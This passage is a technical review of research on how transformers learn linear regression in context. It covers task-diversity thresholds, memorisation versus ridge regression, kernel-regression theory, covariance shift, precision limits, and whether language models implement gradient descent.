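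The bound concerns how much worse the trained layer is than the best single gradient step. One term shrinks exponentially as training continues. The other is proportional to

D log(k)/k,

where D is an effective dimension. It roughly counts the entries of Γ that training has time to learn, each weighted by the variance of the directions it connects. For isotropic inputs and large k, D is d², so the layer needs on the order of d² tasks.

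If the input variance is concentrated in a few directions, D can be far smaller than d². When each direction has half the variance of the one before and k is much larger than n³, the bound becomes (n² + log²k)/k up to logarithmic factors and constants, and no longer contains the dimension d.

In this theorem every task has one prompt, so k equals N. For isotropic inputs, d²/k is therefore 1/τ, the same rate as in the formulas of Lu and colleagues when tasks don't repeat. The theorem bounds the amount of training data needed, but it doesn't show how many of the tasks have to be different. Wu and colleagues present it as consistent with the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but those experiments reused each task many times.

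### The transition at one task per dimension

Lu and colleagues vary k and N separately. They measure memorisation as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For one layer of linear attention, this gap changes sharply at κ = 1 when prompts are long and training data is plentiful.

The noiseless case shows why. In a very long prompt, the average (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ equals w, so the layer predicts x′ᵀΓw. Training then only requires Γwⱼ = wⱼ for each of the k training tasks. If k is less than d, these tasks span k dimensions, and the smallest matrix that does this is the projection onto their span. The layer then makes no error on training tasks, but it loses the part of a new task outside their span, which is on average a share 1 − κ of the variance. Once k reaches d, the tasks span the whole space and Γ must be the identity.

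With label noise, Lu and colleagues let α and τ grow together. The gap tends to

(1 − κ)(1 + (α/τ)σ²/(1 + σ²)) for κ < 1,

and to zero for κ > 1. (The paper prints the ratio as τ/α, but its general formula gives α/τ.) The second factor comes from label noise that Γ has fitted in directions outside the span. It tends to 1 if τ grows faster than α.

At finite α, the transition is gradual. The general formulas give the following gaps for unlimited training prompts and σ² = 0.25:

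| Task ratio κ | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 100 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.0026 | below 0.0001 | 0 |

A model can have a small gap and still predict poorly. A model that always predicts zero has no gap, and at α = 2 a single step still has an excess error of 0.38 after training on unlimited tasks.

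Lu and colleagues also measured the gap in a softmax transformer with two blocks, at α = 1 and d = 20, 40 and 80. The curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided when plotted against κ, which supports measuring task variety as the number of tasks per dimension. The gap approached zero at a κ somewhat below 1, so this network needed fewer tasks than the linear theory predicts.

### Why stored tasks cover so little

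The memorising estimator also gets better at new tasks as k grows, but extremely slowly. In a long prompt, the estimator puts nearly all its weight on the stored vector closest to the true w, so the error is the squared distance between the two. Lu and colleagues estimate this distance by treating all task vectors as random points on a sphere.

Two vectors on a sphere of radius 1 have squared distance 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. A random vector's cosine with a given vector exceeds c with probability roughly (1 − c²)^(d/2), so finding one that close takes about (1 − c²)^(−d/2) stored vectors. An error of 0.2 requires c = 0.9, or about 2.3ᵈ vectors. For d = 20 this is around 16 million, similar to the earlier estimate by Garg and colleagues. For d = 100 it is around 10³⁶.

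If k grows only in proportion to d, the closest stored vector becomes almost orthogonal to w as d increases. The memorising estimator's error on new tasks then tends to 2, twice the error of always predicting zero. Linear attention avoids this problem because the training tasks only have to span the space rather than cover it densely.

Raventós and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the transformer was about equally close to ridge regression at d = 8, 16 and 32, while the memorising estimator was further from ridge regression at higher d. A similar estimate for Gaussian task vectors gives the closest of the 2²⁰ tasks an error of about 0.05 at d = 8 and about 0.5 at d = 32, even with unlimited examples in the prompt.

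### One task per dimension or two thousand

At d = 8, the linear theory predicts a transition at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of at least 16,384. The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The transition, at κ = 1, is where the gap between new and training tasks closes, whereas the threshold is the number of tasks beyond which training on more prompts no longer moves the network towards memorisation. Well below that threshold, above about 64 training tasks (κ = 8), the transformer already outperformed the memorising estimator on new tasks.

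The architectures also differ. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention cannot express the memorising estimator. That estimator needs exponentials that can give almost all the weight to one stored vector, whereas one layer of linear attention computes a low-degree polynomial of the prompt. The layer can fit the covariance of the training tasks but can't store the tasks individually, so it has nothing more to memorise once about d tasks have fixed the covariance.

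An 8-layer transformer can keep memorising well beyond this point. This explanation fits both the higher thresholds of larger networks and the lower threshold of the 4-layer one. The theoretical value k ≈ d is therefore better understood as the number of tasks needed to learn a gradient step than as the number needed to stop a large network from memorising.

### Kernel regression generalises first and memorises later

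Turnbull and Simon studied the same problem with kernel regression, which has no attention and no layers. It joins all the numbers in a prompt into one vector and compares this vector with every training prompt, using a fixed similarity function called a kernel. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Training sets only the weights, so the model can't learn features.

Kernels of the type they analyse fit simple functions first. As the number of training prompts grows, the predictor picks up polynomials of increasing degree:

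- The first-degree part applies the average training task to the query.
- The third-degree part is close to Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′)/(n + d + 1) when the average task is zero.
- Higher odd degrees depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness and kurtosis, and pull predictions towards the stored tasks.

The third-degree part is the gradient step of size n/(n + d + 1) that one linear attention layer learns from noiseless isotropic prompts, so kernel regression gives the same formula without attention. The predictor can do well on new tasks before it memorises because the gradient step is a low-degree piece of the memorising estimator, and the pieces that identify individual tasks come later.

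In an experiment with d = 5, n = 7 and k = 16, kernel regression followed these predictions up to 50,000 training prompts, the largest number tested. Reaching the memorisation phase took far more data, so Turnbull and Simon used random-feature networks. These keep their features nearly fixed but can train on a continuous stream of prompts. Their error on new tasks fell between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts and rose again after about 10⁷.

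Turnbull and Simon estimate that kernel regression, which has no attention, needs about n²d²/2 training prompts to learn the third-degree part, while linear attention needs on the order of d². At n = 15, this is more than 100 times as many. Attention multiplies labels by inner products by design, while kernel regression has to learn these products from among all the other combinations of numbers in the prompt.

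The theory also implies that the number of tasks matters mainly because larger random samples look more Gaussian. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so its higher-order statistics give a network nothing more to memorise. In one test with d = 3 and n = 96, Turnbull and Simon chose four training tasks with zero mean and identity covariance. A random-feature network solved new tasks almost perfectly and showed no memorisation after 10⁹ prompts.

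They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers with d = 8 and 256 training tasks, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. All the task sets had the same mean and covariance but differed in the fourth-order statistic behind kurtosis. With an ordinary random set, the network first approached ridge regression and then memorised. Reducing this statistic to 30% of its value delayed memorisation, and removing it prevented memorisation for the whole run. This is good evidence that the kernel theory applies to transformers in this respect, although it comes from specially constructed tasks at one problem size.

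The two papers disagree about what happens above the threshold. Turnbull and Simon think a network that solves new tasks has not yet fitted the memorising estimator, and in their theory every kernel predictor eventually memorises. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold did not move when they trained four times as long. This is evidence against undertraining as the explanation, but if higher-degree terms need many times more data, training four times as long may not be enough to rule it out.

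Feature learning matters more when the tasks are not linear. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied labels that are a fixed nonlinear function of w·x, plus noise. One model applied fixed nonlinear features to the inputs before linear attention. The other applied attention to the raw inputs and then learned a nonlinear function of the result. (Gu and colleagues call the first a kernel learner, but it has an attention layer, unlike the model of Turnbull and Simon.)

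The fixed-feature model needs prompts with about dᵐ examples to use the degree-m part of the target. The feature-learning model can use all the parts once n is proportional to d, and it typically needs fewer training prompts. When there are few training tasks and many prompts, the fixed-feature model can still have a lower error on those tasks. Most of these predictions rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the results on prompt length also have proofs.

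### The prior implied by a trained network

Most evidence for the switch from memorising to ridge regression comes from comparing predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a prediction trained on squared error reveals only the average of the posterior distribution over w, and two very different posteriors can have the same average. In one of their examples, a Gaussian prior and a prior with most of its mass near zero both give the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) after a single observation.

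One method recovers the whole distribution over tasks by using the transformer to generate data. The transformer outputs a probability distribution over labels, divided into bins. Starting from an empty prompt, the method repeatedly supplies a random input, samples a label from the transformer's output and adds the pair to the prompt. Fitting a regression to the completed sequence gives one task vector. Repeating the process many times gives a set of samples from the prior implied by the transformer's predictions. Starting from a real prompt gives samples from the posterior instead.

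These samples also showed the shift from memorised tasks to the Gaussian prior as k increases. They showed transient generalisation too, in which a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approaches the Gaussian solution and later specialises to its training tasks. Neither effect is therefore just a by-product of comparing average predictions. The method requires that the order of the examples has little effect on the network's output, which is only approximately true of a trained transformer.

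### Which directions the tasks cover

The results so far use task vectors with equal variance in every direction. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead draw them from a mixture of Gaussians, each confined to a low-dimensional subspace. They prove that one linear attention layer can solve tasks anywhere in the combined span of the training subspaces, including regions between the subspaces that contain no training tasks. The layer cannot generalise beyond that span, and its error depends on the angle between the test subspace and the training subspaces.

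The κ = 1 transition occurs because k random tasks span only k dimensions. For long noiseless prompts, a layer that has learned the projection onto the span of the training tasks makes a relative error of sin²θ on a task at angle θ to that span. Adding more tasks within the span doesn't reduce this error.

Kwon and colleagues also show that a mixture can speed up training. They compare a mixture of two overlapping subspaces with a single Gaussian that covers the same span and has the same total variance. In the mixture, every task uses the shared directions, so these have more variance and the layer learns them sooner, then quickly learns the rest. A GPT-2-style network with d = 15 also had a shorter initial plateau, where the loss hardly changes, when trained on a mixture.

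Directions can also be rare in training without being absent. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the theory of Lu and colleagues to training and test tasks with different covariance matrices, C_train and C_test. One part of the error depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other is the misalignment error,

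(1/d) tr(C_test K),

where K is a matrix with the same eigenvectors as C_train. For τ > 1, K is largest in the directions where the training tasks vary least.

When training prompts are unlimited, K is the square of the fraction of a task's component in a given direction that the layer leaves unlearned. This fraction is s/(r + s), where r is the variance of the k training tasks in that direction, relative to an average of 1, and s = (1 + σ²)/α. At α = 2 and σ² = 0.01, K is 0.04 for r = 2 and 0.70 for r = 0.1. Longer prompts reduce s, so a layer trained on them makes smaller errors in directions where the training tasks vary little.

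More training tasks can make predictions worse when the test tasks lie mainly in weak directions. Letey and colleagues found this in their theory and in simulations at d = 120. This is probably because a layer trained on more tasks responds more strongly in many directions, which also lets more of the prompt's random variation into the prediction. For test tasks in weak directions, this variation adds error that the stronger response does almost nothing to offset.

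The misalignment error also predicted the performance of a two-layer softmax transformer at d = 20, and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the network's error across test distributions. The simpler measure tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from checking whether the test tasks lie in directions that were weak in training. The two covariance matrices had the same eigenvectors in all these tests, so the tests didn't cover cases where the main directions differ.

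Training on a different task distribution from the one used at test time can lower the test error. Letey and colleagues gave the tasks a variance proportional to i^(−p) in the i-th direction, with p = 0.9 at test time. When there were few training tasks, a somewhat larger p in training lowered the test error because it concentrated the limited data on the most important directions. Too large a p left the other directions uncovered and raised the error. The advantage faded as κ grew and the layer could learn more directions.

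## Whether a trained model runs a general regression solver

Besides solving new tasks, a general regression solver such as OLS works for inputs of any scale and covariance, and on noiseless labels only rounding error limits its accuracy. Transformers trained in the usual way have neither property. Gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails some tests of these properties, so what a transformer's failure implies about its algorithm depends on the test.

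### What each algorithm would tolerate

OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent all give predictions that are linear in the labels, so multiplying every label by ten multiplies the prediction by ten and leaves the relative error unchanged. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change the predictions, unless gradient descent uses a preconditioner that suits particular directions. Rescaling the inputs doesn't affect OLS, but it makes a fixed gradient step too large or too small.

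The table shows how each change affects the relative error on noiseless prompts with at least as many examples as dimensions.

| Change to the prompt | OLS | Plain gradient steps | Preconditioned gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger labels | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Rotated inputs | no effect | no effect | can fail |
| Rescaled inputs | no effect | can fail | can fail |

A network that fails on rescaled inputs can't be running OLS, but it could be running gradient descent. A network whose relative error grows when only the labels get larger isn't running any of these algorithms exactly.

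### Directions missing from training

Hill and colleagues used 20-dimensional inputs and 40 noiseless examples, as in Garg and colleagues' main experiment, but restricted the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the 12-layer network on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space. For comparison, they ran OLS both on the full inputs and on the inputs' projections onto the training subspace.

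The two OLS columns below give the share of label variance that each method should leave unexplained after 40 examples, according to the textbook formulas.

| Test inputs | OLS | OLS on projected inputs | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training subspace | 0 | 0 | low error, but orders of magnitude above OLS |
| Orthogonal subspace | 0 | 1 | fails |
| Full space | 0 | 0.67 | fails |

When Hill and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs in different proportions, the network's error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar input. The error did not match that of OLS on projected inputs, so the network doesn't simply ignore the unfamiliar directions and solve the rest of the problem.

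This is strong evidence that the model does not run OLS, ridge regression or plain gradient descent, which treat all directions alike. It is weaker evidence against preconditioned gradient descent, because the learned matrix can be wrong in directions that never occurred in training. The training loss also barely depends on how well the network encodes those directions, since every training input has a zero component along them.

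Training for two or three times as long did not noticeably narrow the network's gap to OLS on inputs from the training subspace. But the ridge regression baseline was also orders of magnitude worse than OLS, because any fixed penalty causes some error when the labels are noiseless. The network's gap on these inputs therefore rules out exact OLS but not ridge regression.

Hill and colleagues got nearly identical results when they restricted the task vectors instead of the inputs. This version is weaker evidence, because even the best predictor for the training prompts would fail the test. If every training task lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, the best predictor estimates only 10 coefficients. Given 40 examples of a task orthogonal to that subspace, this predictor's error would be 1.34 times the label variance, worse than always predicting zero.

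Hill and colleagues trained networks on tasks restricted to subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and the networks used this restriction to get by with fewer examples. Their error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace, whereas ordinary least squares (OLS) would have needed 20 examples in each case. However, OLS was far more precise once it had 20 examples, and the networks failed on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

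*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2025) reports the same failure in a six-layer GPT-2-style network trained with d = 20 on tasks from a 5-dimensional subspace. With enough examples, the network's relative error on tasks at angle θ to that subspace matched the sin²θ error of linear attention, so the failure is not limited to linear attention.

### A signature of unfamiliar prompts

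Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the network's final hidden vectors at the input positions and computed the main directions in which these vectors varied. On prompts like those in training, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same for every prompt. They call this pair a spectral signature. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

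The signature detects unfamiliar prompts. Hill and colleagues measured how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual pair, and fitted a 95% confidence region to the results for familiar prompts. New prompts from the training subspace fell inside the region 94% of the time, compared with 19% for orthogonal prompts. For a network trained on the full space, both figures were above 90%. Prompts with a closer match also tended to have lower prediction error.

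The signature shows where the network is reliable, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. A network that outputs one number per position could concentrate its final vectors in a few directions whatever method its earlier layers used. Hill and colleagues say they have not worked out how the signature arises in training or how it depends on the parts of the architecture.

### Where precision is lost

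In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu and colleagues investigated why their earlier transformers had stalled at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with d = 5 and n = 20 (α = 4). At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent does, as Fu and colleagues had also found. But 64 layers did little better than 32, and the deepest networks stalled near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent run to convergence reaches about 10⁻¹⁴ in the same 32-bit arithmetic.

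A second test provides better evidence about the algorithm. The team trained a 12-layer transformer and then made the task vectors, and therefore the labels, ten times larger. The squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, whereas it would have risen by a factor of 100 for any method that is linear in the labels. A limited number of steps can explain a plateau in precision, but not this increase.

The architecture is part of the problem. Gradient descent needs three operations: copying numbers between positions, applying fixed linear maps, and multiplying numbers from the prompt together. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. Adding attention heads or widening the network helped little. Liu and colleagues also proved that one softmax attention head in a single layer can't square its inputs exactly,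 though this doesn't rule out deeper networks approximating multiplication closely. Layer normalization also reduced precision, by a factor of more than 1,000 in some of their experiments.

The team next replaced attention with gated convolutions, which multiply and add numbers without a softmax. A 100-layer network with weights set by hand ran gradient descent to an error of 10⁻¹³. When they trained the same architecture on regression prompts in the usual way, it did no better than a transformer, so an architecture's ability to represent gradient descent precisely does not ensure that training will reach that precision.

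The remaining problem was optimisation. Each training step estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of problems. Once the error is very low, gradients from different batches point in nearly unrelated directions, so their noise hides the direction of further improvement. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the gradients from different batches aligned, then lowered the learning rate when they aligned and raised it when they did not. They also averaged the weight updates over time, which reduced the error by a factor of up to 100,000.

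With these changes, three-layer networks learned to compute a single gradient step with an error of 10⁻¹³. Both gated convolutions and linear attention reached this precision. Repeating the trained step solved whole regression problems with an error of about 10⁻¹². But the training target was the gradient itself, so the experiment doesn't show that networks discover gradient descent when they only have to predict labels. The method also became unstable when the researchers trained a network to do more than four steps at once.

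High precision didn't guarantee generality either. On larger task vectors, repeated gated convolutions lost far less accuracy than the transformer. Linear attention lost almost as much as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged, even though it had learned the step almost as precisely as the gated convolutions had on the training distribution.

Apart from helping to identify the algorithm, this level of precision matters in scientific computing, where small errors can accumulate over many steps.

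### A stored inverse covariance

The sensitivity to input covariance has a simple explanation in linear attention. When every training prompt shares an input covariance Λ, a layer trained on long prompts learns the preconditioner Λ⁻¹. This is a fact about the training data, stored in the weights. Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens when a long noiseless test prompt has a different covariance Λ′. The layer then predicts

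x′ᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w,

where the right answer is x′ᵀw.

If Λ′ equals Λ, the two matrices cancel and the prediction is right for every w, including task vectors much larger than those in training. It is also right for queries from a different distribution, because only the examples' covariance has to cancel. But multiplying all the inputs by c makes the prediction c² times the right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer isn't running OLS, even though their predictions may look alike on ordinary prompts.

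In their theory, one linear attention layer handles larger task vectors because its predictions are linear in the labels. The 12-layer softmax transformer in Liu and colleagues' experiments did not handle them, so covariance can't fully explain why standard networks fail.

Bordelon and colleagues extended the calculation to L linear attention layers that share one learned matrix. After full training on long prompts with covariance Λ, the excess error under covariance Λ′ is

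(1/d) tr[(Mᴸ)ᵀ Λ′ Mᴸ], where M = I − Λ⁻¹Λ′,

for task vectors w ~ N(0, I/d). If both covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, each direction can be considered separately. Let r be the variance in a direction at test time divided by its variance in training. The layers then leave a share (1 − r)²ᴸ of the signal in that direction unexplained:

| Layers L | r = 0.25 (inputs halved) | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 4 (inputs doubled) |
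|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 1 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 1 | 6,561 |
| 8 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 1 | 43 million |

Each layer takes a gradient step of fixed size. When the inputs have become smaller, the steps are too small but still make progress, so extra layers correct the mistake. When the variance has more than doubled, the steps are so large that they diverge, and extra layers make the mistake much worse.

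Rotating the covariance can raise the error as much as rescaling it. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1, and each strong direction is paired with a weak one. Rotating every pair by 10 degrees leaves the total variance unchanged, but the formula above then gives a single layer an error of 0.78, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Rotating by 90 degrees swaps the strong and weak directions and raises the error to about 308, because the layer then multiplies strong inputs by factors it learned for weak ones. Bordelon and colleagues found in their own example that the error grew with the angle of rotation at every depth they tried.

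### Training on varied covariances

These results may arise because the training data favored a shortcut. If the input covariance never changes, a network can store the inverse covariance without increasing its training loss. Varying the covariance between prompts removes this advantage.

Varied training doesn't make a single linear attention layer a general regression solver. Zhang and colleagues gave each prompt its own diagonal covariance matrix, with variances drawn from an exponential distribution of mean 1. The layer has to use one fixed matrix for all of these prompts. In the limit of long prompts, the best fixed matrix multiplies every direction by 1/3, so the average prediction is a third of the right answer, and a third of the signal's variance remains unexplained.

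More layers help here, because several gradient steps of different sizes can suit a range of variances. If a network takes L plain steps and each has its best size, the lowest possible error on these long prompts is

2/((L + 1)(L + 2)).

This gives an error of 1/3 after one step, as above, and 1/6 after two steps of sizes 1/2 and 1/6. After twelve steps, the error is about 1%. But when all prompts share one covariance, a single preconditioned step reaches zero error in the same limit.

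Bordelon and colleagues analysed a different kind of variation, in which all prompts share the same variances but their directions are randomly rotated. A fixed matrix can't store the right inverse covariance for every prompt, since the high-variance directions change. They found that gradient flow from zero keeps the learned matrix a multiple of the identity, so the trained model performs gradient descent without a preconditioner. This method works for any rotation, and greater depth reduces its error even when α → ∞.

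They also calculated how fast the error falls with depth when the variances follow a power law. Suppose the variance in the k-th direction falls as k^(−ν), and the signal variance beyond the first k directions falls as k^(−νβ). With unlimited examples, width and training time, the error then falls as L^(−β), where L is the number of layers. Roughly, L steps can learn the directions whose variance is at least 1/L of the largest, which are about the first L^(1/ν), and the rest of the signal remains as error. If β is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the error. In their experiments, softmax networks trained with an ordinary optimiser also improved with depth.

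Standard transformers also benefit from varied training. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with d = 20 on 40, 70 or 100 examples per prompt. They trained some networks only on isotropic inputs and others on inputs with the exponentially distributed variances. The networks trained on isotropic inputs handled varied covariances of the same overall scale, which a single linear layer can't do, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Varied training improved the results at these larger variances, but the networks still did not match OLS at nine times the variance.

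Other experiments support this. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) drew each input variance from the range 0 to 2 during training, with d = 8, and reports better performance under covariance shift. Hill and colleagues trained a network on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale. When inputs were rescaled, its error grew much less than that of a network trained at a single scale.

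### Which criticisms this answers

A model trained on prompts with different covariances need not store the inverse of any particular one, contrary to one criticism of trained models. When the covariance rotates between prompts, Bordelon and colleagues' model learns a procedure that uses the prompt's own inputs. Fu and colleagues' 12-layer network solved prompts with random input directions, which suggests that a standard transformer can also learn such a procedure.

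A trained model handles changes of scale only partly, because its learned step size is still a fixed number in the weights and will overshoot on sufficiently large inputs. Similarly, the theorem of Xue and colleagues about repeating a layer during training guarantees improvement only for test variances below the sum of the two training variances.

Random rotation leaves no directions out of training, so it doesn't show that a network trained on half of the space can handle the other half. Hill and colleagues tested whether it can. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that training tasks from several subspaces are enough to cover their combined span, but this concerns task vectors, not inputs.

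Varying the covariance should not change the precision results, because it does not make softmax attention multiply more accurately or reduce the noise in training gradients. There is also no clear reason why it would fix the failure on larger labels.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-2-style networks' error also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than those in training, with or without varied covariances. They suspect that the position codes are the cause. The network learns a separate code for each position, so the codes for positions beyond the training length keep their random starting values.

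Even a network with a known closed-form mechanism may have limits of this kind. Hagiwara identified such a mechanism for regression with one input variable, but drew the test queries from the same distribution as the training inputs and left other queries to future work.

### Language models trained on text

All these networks trained on regression problems, whereas language models learn to predict text. The claim that language models also learn from prompts by gradient descent goes back to *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The paper described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that the examples in a prompt change the model's behaviour much as a few training steps on them would.

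Their argument starts from a single linear layer with weights W. Fine-tuning it by gradient descent on inputs xᵢ adds a matrix ΔW = Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where eᵢ is the error signal at the layer's output multiplied by the step size. For a new input x′, the output changes by

ΔWx′ = Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x′).

The change that gradient descent makes to a linear layer's output can be written as linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues used this identity in reverse, treating attention to the examples as a temporary weight update. They also compared GPT models given examples in the prompt with the same models fine-tuned on those examples. On several text classification tasks, the two procedures had similar effects on the models' predictions and attention.

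The identity is true but proves little, because every linear attention layer computes a sum of this form, whatever its values are. The sum is a gradient step only if the values equal the error signals of some loss. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression model, the values carry the labels in the first layer and the residuals in deeper layers. The identity gives no reason to expect a language model's values to be error signals, and it covers only attention without a softmax.

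Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised several objections to extending the regression results to language models:

- The regression experiments trained networks explicitly to learn from examples in a prompt. In language models, this ability emerges from training on ordinary text.
- The weights in the theoretical constructions have properties that the weights of real language models lack.
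- In-context learning and gradient descent differ in how much they depend on the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once doesn't depend on their order at all.

They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The two procedures changed the model's output distribution differently, and the performance gap varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

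*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) questioned the similarity scores behind the original claim. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, had scores comparable to those of trained models, so high scores are not evidence that a model has learned to run gradient descent. The paper also points out that each layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning sends error signals back from the output through every layer. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction as the forward pass was more similar to in-context learning.

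Another difficulty is that a language model may recognise a familiar task instead of learning a new one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that altering the labels in a prompt doesn't drastically reduce performance. Gradient descent on those labels would learn the wrong rule. Min and colleagues suggested that the examples mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out.

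More recent work tries to separate recognition from learning. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some of the words in classification prompts with unrelated words. In one version, the replacements followed a fixed, reversible code, which a model could in principle work out from the examples. In the other, the replacements were not reversible. Language models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible code. This is evidence that they learn something new from the prompt, because these codes are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. The difference doesn't indicate which learning algorithm they use, and gradient descent is only one candidate.

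Other evidence from 2025 suggests that in-context learning on language data generally solves only tasks from the training distribution. Kwon and colleagues attribute this finding to Wang and colleagues. This limit resembles the regression networks' failures outside their training subspaces, but language tasks have no agreed equivalent of a subspace or an angle, so nobody can yet measure how far a new task lies from the training data. Hill and colleagues leave open whether their regression findings extend to tasks such as translation and writing code.
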